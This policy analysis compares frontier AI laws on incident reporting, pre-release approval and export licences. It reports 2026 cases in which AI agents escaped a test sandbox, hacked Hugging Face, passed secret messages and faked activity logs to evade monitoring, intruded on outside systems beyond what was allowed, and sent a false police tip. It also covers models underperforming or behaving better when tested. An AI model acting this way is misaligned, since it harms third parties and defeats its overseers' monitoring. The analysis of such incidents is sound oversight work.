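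Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model might deliberately underperform, which the Code includes in its definition of deception, or it might behave better than it does in ordinary use. In either case the developer could report in good faith exactly what it saw and still mislead the regulator, so the ban on false statements would not help. The Code suggests that signatories document how a test environment differs from real use, and try to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. These steps may expose the problem, but a regulator can't assume that a good score will carry over to real use.

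### The free-speech objection in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and this protection extends to companies. A developer could argue that a state requiring it to write about catastrophic risk is forcing it to take a position on a disputed subject. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel particular speech. The state must then show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

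California has lost several cases of this kind. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a state law that made pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on controversial questions and were not commercial speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children coming across harmful content. It treated the assessments as compelled speech even though they were to be confidential.

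The states' best reply comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. It allows a state to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a commercial service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The interest can be something other than preventing deception. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the regional appeals court relied on *Zauderer* to uphold a city's rule that phone shops give customers a notice about radiation exposure.

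Requirements to disclose release dates and supported languages easily fit *Zauderer*. Requirements to disclose test scores probably do too, although a court might doubt that a confidential filing with an emergency agency is commercial speech. Requirements to disclose risk assessments are more open to challenge because the assessments involve judgement about events that may never happen. But the *NetChoice* court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk from a business's services might be acceptable, and that the problem was requiring companies to judge lawful content. SB 53 mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it lets developers describe their work in their own terms.

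A challenger could answer that a model's help with a weapon consists of words, so the law does regulate content. SB 53 reduces this problem by excluding information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than such a model. It also has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the duty to summarise risk assessments, developers would still have to publish the basic facts about each model.

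## Reporting incidents: what counts and how fast

Whether the government learns of an incident depends on how the law defines one and what starts the reporting period. Both provisions were tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. California had the only state frontier law in force at the time, and the agency that receives reports under it said that the largest of these cases did not have to be reported.

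### The definition in the three American laws

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". In the text that AGORA reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
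- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. On the natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not qualify as catastrophic harm.

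Only the deception category does not require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, SB 53 would not require a report until somebody was hurt. The harm requirement also weakens the act's emergency rule. Under that rule, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, after learning that a critical safety incident poses an imminent and serious danger to somebody's life or physical safety. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it leads to an injury, so the rule does not apply in time to help prevent the first one.

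New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so they have the same gap for stolen weights. Reports in each state cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, they do so through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. All three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws.

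### Serious incidents in the EU and network incidents in China

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
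- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must track such incidents, report them to the AI Office, set out possible corrective measures and, as appropriate, inform national authorities.

In the EU, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, even if the model's role was indirect. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a suicide, its provider might well have to tell the AI Office. The same death would probably fit none of California's four categories of reportable incident. The EU definition has no category for deception, though, so an incident in which a model hid its actions from its developer and harmed nobody could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

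The EU's Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. Article 3 does not list these breaches, so a provider could argue that a break-in that caused no serious harm is not a serious incident.

China has no incident-reporting duty specific to frontier models. The nearest equivalent is the Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since November 2025, which apply to companies that run networks in China or provide services over them. The measures grade incidents by damage and require reports for those graded "relatively major" or above. A leak of more than a million people's personal data reaches that grade, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The duty falls mainly on the operator of the damaged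 network, so if a Chinese developer's model broke into another company's network, the victim would have a clearer duty to report than the developer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI separately require providers to report illegal content that their models produce for the public, but that duty doesn't cover what a model does inside a laboratory.

### When the clock starts

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
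|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Cal OES |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
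| All three states, where death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses this risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code (signatories) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | As under the act |
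| China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies | An incident of "relatively major" grade or worse | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; otherwise the provincial cyberspace authority |

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a developer's staff find strong signs on 1 June that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and the company confirms this on 22 June. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on 4 June. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 June, which would make the report due on 7 July.

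City & State (2025) reported that the New York governor's proposal followed California by giving developers 15 days to report and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. The legislature negotiated a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test instead, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) retains both. A developer that reports this early will get some facts wrong, but all three states let it file an amended report later. Under the EU's Code, a signatory follows its initial report with updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

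The three states would also accept reports made under a federal scheme, if one existed, once a state agency had designated the federal rules as at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they sent it to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also requires independent audits.

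### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

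OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how hard it can be to say when a company discovered an incident. In mid-May, during training, agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for one another. An internal team saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise its significance. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

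At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. Nobody stole the models' weights, nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but under SB 53 that counts only if somebody is hurt.

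The deception category is harder to judge. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the result partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some of the hidden communication also began in training, before the test. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the research non-profit METR found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deception to avoid monitoring.

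The remaining requirement is that the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and on that description a developer could reasonably have filed a report. Cal OES concluded that the incident did not meet the requirement. The text also supports that reading, since a model's skill at cheating on a test can be alarming without making 50 deaths more likely. But the developer makes this judgement first, and Cal OES could consider the question in August only because OpenAI had already published the facts.

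If the deception category had applied, the deadline would have been in early August if counted from the day OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face, or around mid-June if counted from the internal team's observations in May. Nobody outside OpenAI has established what the company knew in May. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

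New York's and Illinois's laws, which were not yet in force, would have raised the same question with a shorter deadline. The EU's duty already applied, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, which probably falls outside the EU's rules on models placed on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If that model was on the EU market and the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI, as a signatory of the Code, had to report it to the AI Office by about 25 July. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name any agency. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office received a report.

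### The three intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, the first in April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Unlike OpenAI's models, they had not broken out of their test environment. One model took credentials, reached several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped when it concluded that its target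 was real.

Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not require a report of these intrusions. They injured nobody and did not approach catastrophic damage. The deception category does not fit either, because the models were mostly mistaken about their situation and were not trying to fool Anthropic. In the EU, the arguments are the same as for OpenAI. If any of the models was on the EU market and the Code's cybersecurity deadline applied, the report was due on 29 July, five days after Anthropic identified the incidents and a day before it published them. Anthropic says it notified its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. It does not mention a report to any government in its account, and none is publicly known.

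Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. The first incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have started to run during that time, so a shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay.

Other cases came out over the following weeks. Meta disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so the government was the first to know.

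### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without authorisation in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In one, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

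None of the frontier AI laws appears to have required a report. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and this one may not have used enough computation to count as a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it. Even for a larger model, a false tip that police discard is neither an injury nor a catastrophe, and would be hard to classify as serious harm under EU law. The police eventually learned of the incident, but no report to Cal OES or the AI Office is publicly known.

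The direct harm was small, but a slightly different tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and Anthropic would have had no more reason to notice it sooner. The case also shows that a model can affect outsiders without breaking into any system, since anyone can fill in a public form.

### How the gap arose, and proposals to close it

California's legislators knowingly left out some incidents that cause no actual harm. In 2025, a California State Senate press release for SB 53 gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injuries. Later amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. New York also narrowed its definition. An early bill published by the New York State Senate covered incidents that gave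 demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including some autonomous behaviour by a model, but the final act replaced this with California's definition.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had used a risk-based definition in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example through a critical failure of a developer's controls. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right, since the failure of a test environment built to contain hacking models is a good example of a critical failure of controls. In September he went further and joined other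 lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down development.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 21 August, asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, by which OpenAI meant conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

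Because of the word "could", an incident would no longer have to cause an injury to be reportable. OpenAI's wording covers the break-in at Hugging Face and at least two of the three Anthropic intrusions. It does not cover the police tip, which involved no security controls, and it might not have covered what OpenAI's internal team saw in May, when the agents were mostly exploiting OpenAI's own systems. Those early signs were arguably the most useful thing a regulator could have learned, because they came more than a month before the attack.

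The legislature had little time to act on the request because its session ended within two weeks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). In September the governor signed two laws on independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but these laws set standards for auditors and do not change what a developer must report. Senator Josh Becker's planned Frontier AI Safety Act, which KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) described in October, concerns spending on safety research and independent verification. On 18 November the state published broad recommendations on safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency response, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As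 AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

As far as is publicly known, SB 53's definition of an incident therefore stands as enacted. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of an incident.

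### Near misses and trivial reports

Cal OES defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This argument has some merit. OpenAI found that during one training run its models increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. If a developer had to report each attempt, an agency could receive thousands of reports a month and miss the few that mattered. Developers might also run fewer difficult tests if they had to report every bad result to the state.

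The opposite risk is that the agency receives no reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the definition is so narrow, a lack of reports could mean that developers are safe, that they are not looking for incidents, or that they have decided theirs don't count. Cal OES must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by January 2027, and a count of zero would be hard to interpret.

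The 2026 cases suggest that a broader definition need not produce an unmanageable number of reports. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 it reviewed, and they made up three incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in July only a small number of outside accounts that its models had used without permission. If developers had been required to report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, with linked events combined in one report, the two companies would have filed perhaps a dozen reports that summer, few enough for an agency to read properly.

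Such reports would also help other developers. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its own incidents within another day. OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, and a company with more to lose might have kept quiet, as companies in other industries often have. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other government bodies, but it does not provide for warning other developers quickly, and a yearly anonymised summary would have come far too late.

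Containment failures that affect nobody outside the company are harder to classify. Requiring a report within 72 hours for each one would be excessive, but somebody should probably have been told about the signs that OpenAI's team saw in May. The internal-use summaries that Cal OES already receives could include a count of these events and a description of the worst. That would add little work, although a quarterly summary might still have arrived too late to prevent the attack in July.

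A broader definition also makes it more important when the reporting period starts. If the duty to report begins on discovery, a developer that never reviews its logs has nothing to report, while one that checks 141,006 runs creates work and legal risk for itself. Without a monitoring duty like the one in OpenAI's proposal, a broader definition would place the greatest burden on the companies that look hardest for their own failures.

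## Approval before release

Unlike the duties described so far, China's filing procedure in practice makes developers wait for an official decision before releasing a model. Several bills in the US Congress would require this by law. Currently, the US federal government examines some models before release but has no general power to block their release.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This criterion comes from older internet rules and covers almost any chatbot open to the public. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers file through local offices of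 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They must also file the underlying algorithm with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this double requirement "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

The CAC gives a service a filing number only once it is satisfied with the service, and providers have to display the number. The measures do not describe filing as a licence, although it requires the CAC's approval, and the Chinese term, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

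The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total a year later at 748, an increase of 446. The CAC added another 48 in January and February 2026. The list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration, and 435 apps and functions had one by the end of 2025.

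The provider carries out the security assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results. The tests come from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and a national standard that follows it closely took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, the provider checks samples of its training data and then tests the model in three ways:

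- it draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable;
- it asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them;
- it asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything political. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and infringement of personal rights. It tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

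Local offices can order an unfiled service to stop. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned a company that was offering access to ChatGPT without an assessment or filing, and ordered it to stop. The CAC said in June 2025 that a national campaign whose targets included unfiled services had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

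China's experience shows that a government can make hundreds of services wait for approval without halting its industry, but it is weaker evidence that approval can contain dangerous capabilities. The CAC's tests are easy to run because they mostly concern what a model says, which an examiner can judge by reading. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes far more time and skill. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally indefinitely without filing.

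### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that this access would last for up to 30 days before the developer shared the model with "other trusted partners". Officials would see the model first, then selected partners, then the public. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

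The administration worked out the details largely in private. It sent draft standards to the developers in July but had not published them by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry supervises its own firms.

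In practice the review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. A developer has good reason to cooperate when the same government can restrict its exports by letter, as it did to Anthropic that June. But an informal request gives the developer no published test to meet, no deadline for an answer and no decision to appeal. The public can't tell whether officials cleared a model, asked for changes or ran out of time.

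### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* identifies the signatories as the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised to adopt:

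- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Trump called this "self-policing". The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". None of the four layers requires a company to show a model to the government, or to wait for anyone outside the company, before releasing it.

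The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the government's part. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

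On 3 December the group met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each is also to announce by then how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, but the announced terms do not specify what the auditor must examine or what happens if it finds a problem. The government also has no penalty for a company that misses the date.

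### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed several ways to replace these promises with law. The main proposals differ most in what a developer would have to do before release.

| Proposal | Testing and reporting | Approval before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations test models | Required | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
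| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers report incidents | Models must meet federal standards before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary, with emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations; wider incident reporting | Not required | Commerce Department |
| American AI Security Act | Developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access, test results and release plans | Review of 30 days, or up to 60 | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
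| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers report incidents within 15 days | Not required | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Outside evaluators; incident reports to the Commerce Department | Not required | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. They nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. Testing under that act would begin before a company used a model internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast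 a company's models gain capabilities, which would let it prohibit fully automated AI research.

Two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. Maloy said that developers should be able "to show they've done their homework" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in June 2027, routine testing would start around December 2028.

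The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to release with the developer. As introduced in July, it would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the revision. All three bills would leave stricter state laws in place.

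The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, takes the unusual approach of letting a developer release a model if the NSA does not finish reviewing it in time. The act therefore resembles a licence only when the agency meets its deadlines. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also create a framework for testing models before release, but would leave incident reporting voluntary.

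The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that helped prompt it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test, and the main model involved was an unreleased prototype.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would go much further. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only with the approval of Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new authority for a charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

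Lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law by 4 December, according to WPXI. Any bill that has not passed by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, though Trump could still veto it.

### Anthropic's draft and the need for a court order

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require the government to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No federal agency other than the Commerce Department could act.

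According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it appears to, since the department would already have to prove that harm. The larger difficulty is that the department would have to prepare a detailed technical case for court about a model that the developer understands far better.

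There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, since an official who can stop a product without giving reasons can use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim attributes the draft partly to the administration's treatment of Anthropic. But courts can protect the company by reviewing a regulator's decision after it takes effect, so the model doesn't have to stay in use while lawyers prepare the case.

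Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require independent testing and let the government block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Government bodies or licensed third parties would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), whereas the October draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, had warned that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

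### The case for a licence

Licensing has had support within the industry as well as among its critics. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before political opinion turned against regulation.

The main attraction of requiring approval before release is that regulators can act before anybody is hurt. Under an incident-reporting law, they may learn that a model is dangerous only after it has caused harm. Licensing also gives developers more reason to disclose information. A company that only has to file a report can disclose as little as the law allows and still release its model on schedule, while a licence applicant that discloses too little risks a refusal or another round of questions.

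A licensing requirement also binds even the company least willing to cooperate. Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The Accord cannot prevent this, because signatories can leave whenever they like and it does not bind companies that never signed.

### Delay, capture and a shortage of examiners

Delaying a release has real disadvantages. A model that can attack a network can usually help to defend one, so delaying its release also delays its use in defence. Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Chinese developers already have to wait for their own regulator, the CAC, which weakens his argument somewhat. But the CAC does not delay internal use, and a slow American system for testing dangerous capabilities could well take longer than a Chinese review of chatbot answers.

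How long a review takes depends largely on who is available to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also notes that there are about five frontier laboratories, few enough that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. If each laboratory released six models a year that needed a 30-day review, examiners would have two or three reviews open at any time, a small caseload by the standards of most licensing agencies. But each review would need people who can test for cyberattacks, weapons and deception, and the laboratories compete for the same people. Gottheimer adds that outside testing firms lack the security clearances for some of this work, which is a reason not to rely on them alone, as testing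 under the MONITOR Act would.

Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a particular danger where only five companies hold most of the expertise. Regulatory moats are less of a worry if the rules apply only to the largest developers, because a start-up can grow for years before it needs approval. They would be a serious problem under Jayapal's framework, which also covers small companies and does not define "AI company".

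Industry groups also object to outside access itself. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a trade association, said the audits in the FRONTIER Act's June predecessor could put trade secrets at risk. This risk is a reason to control what examiners may copy and where they may work afterwards, but treating it as a reason to keep them out would rule out almost any serious inspection.

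### Where to put the gate

Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved. It also would not reduce the other risks that arise while a company uses a model only internally.

The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before internal use. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes.

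Either rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on unapproved releases, because customers and rivals can see when a model is released. Internal use often starts gradually, when a few researchers try an unfinished version of the model on their own work, and the only evidence of when it began is in the company's logs. A regulator would need its own staff inside the company or reliable access to those logs to know that the waiting period had started.

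## Export licences for AI models in the United States

No federal agency has a general power to approve AI models, but an export licence requirement can have much the same effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one for model weights in general but never enforced it. In June 2026, it imposed another on a single company, Anthropic. That requirement lasted 18 days and cut off all ordinary customers worldwide from two models.

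### How an export licence works

An exporter first classifies the item under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list sensitive goods, software and technology by Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips, for example, are listed under 3A090. Items that the EAR cover but do not list are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence.

The exporter then considers who will receive the item, where, and for what purpose. An advanced chip can generally go to a German carmaker without a licence, but not to a Chinese one. Some rules restrict particular users or uses even when the item is unlisted, so a company can't send ordinary software to a foreign missile programme. A company may also need a licence to move an item between two foreign countries (a re-export), to transfer it within one, or to release technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a deemed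 export).

If a company needs a licence and no exception applies, it submits an application through BIS's online system, describing the item, the recipients and the intended use. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications. Under the EAR, the government must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president.

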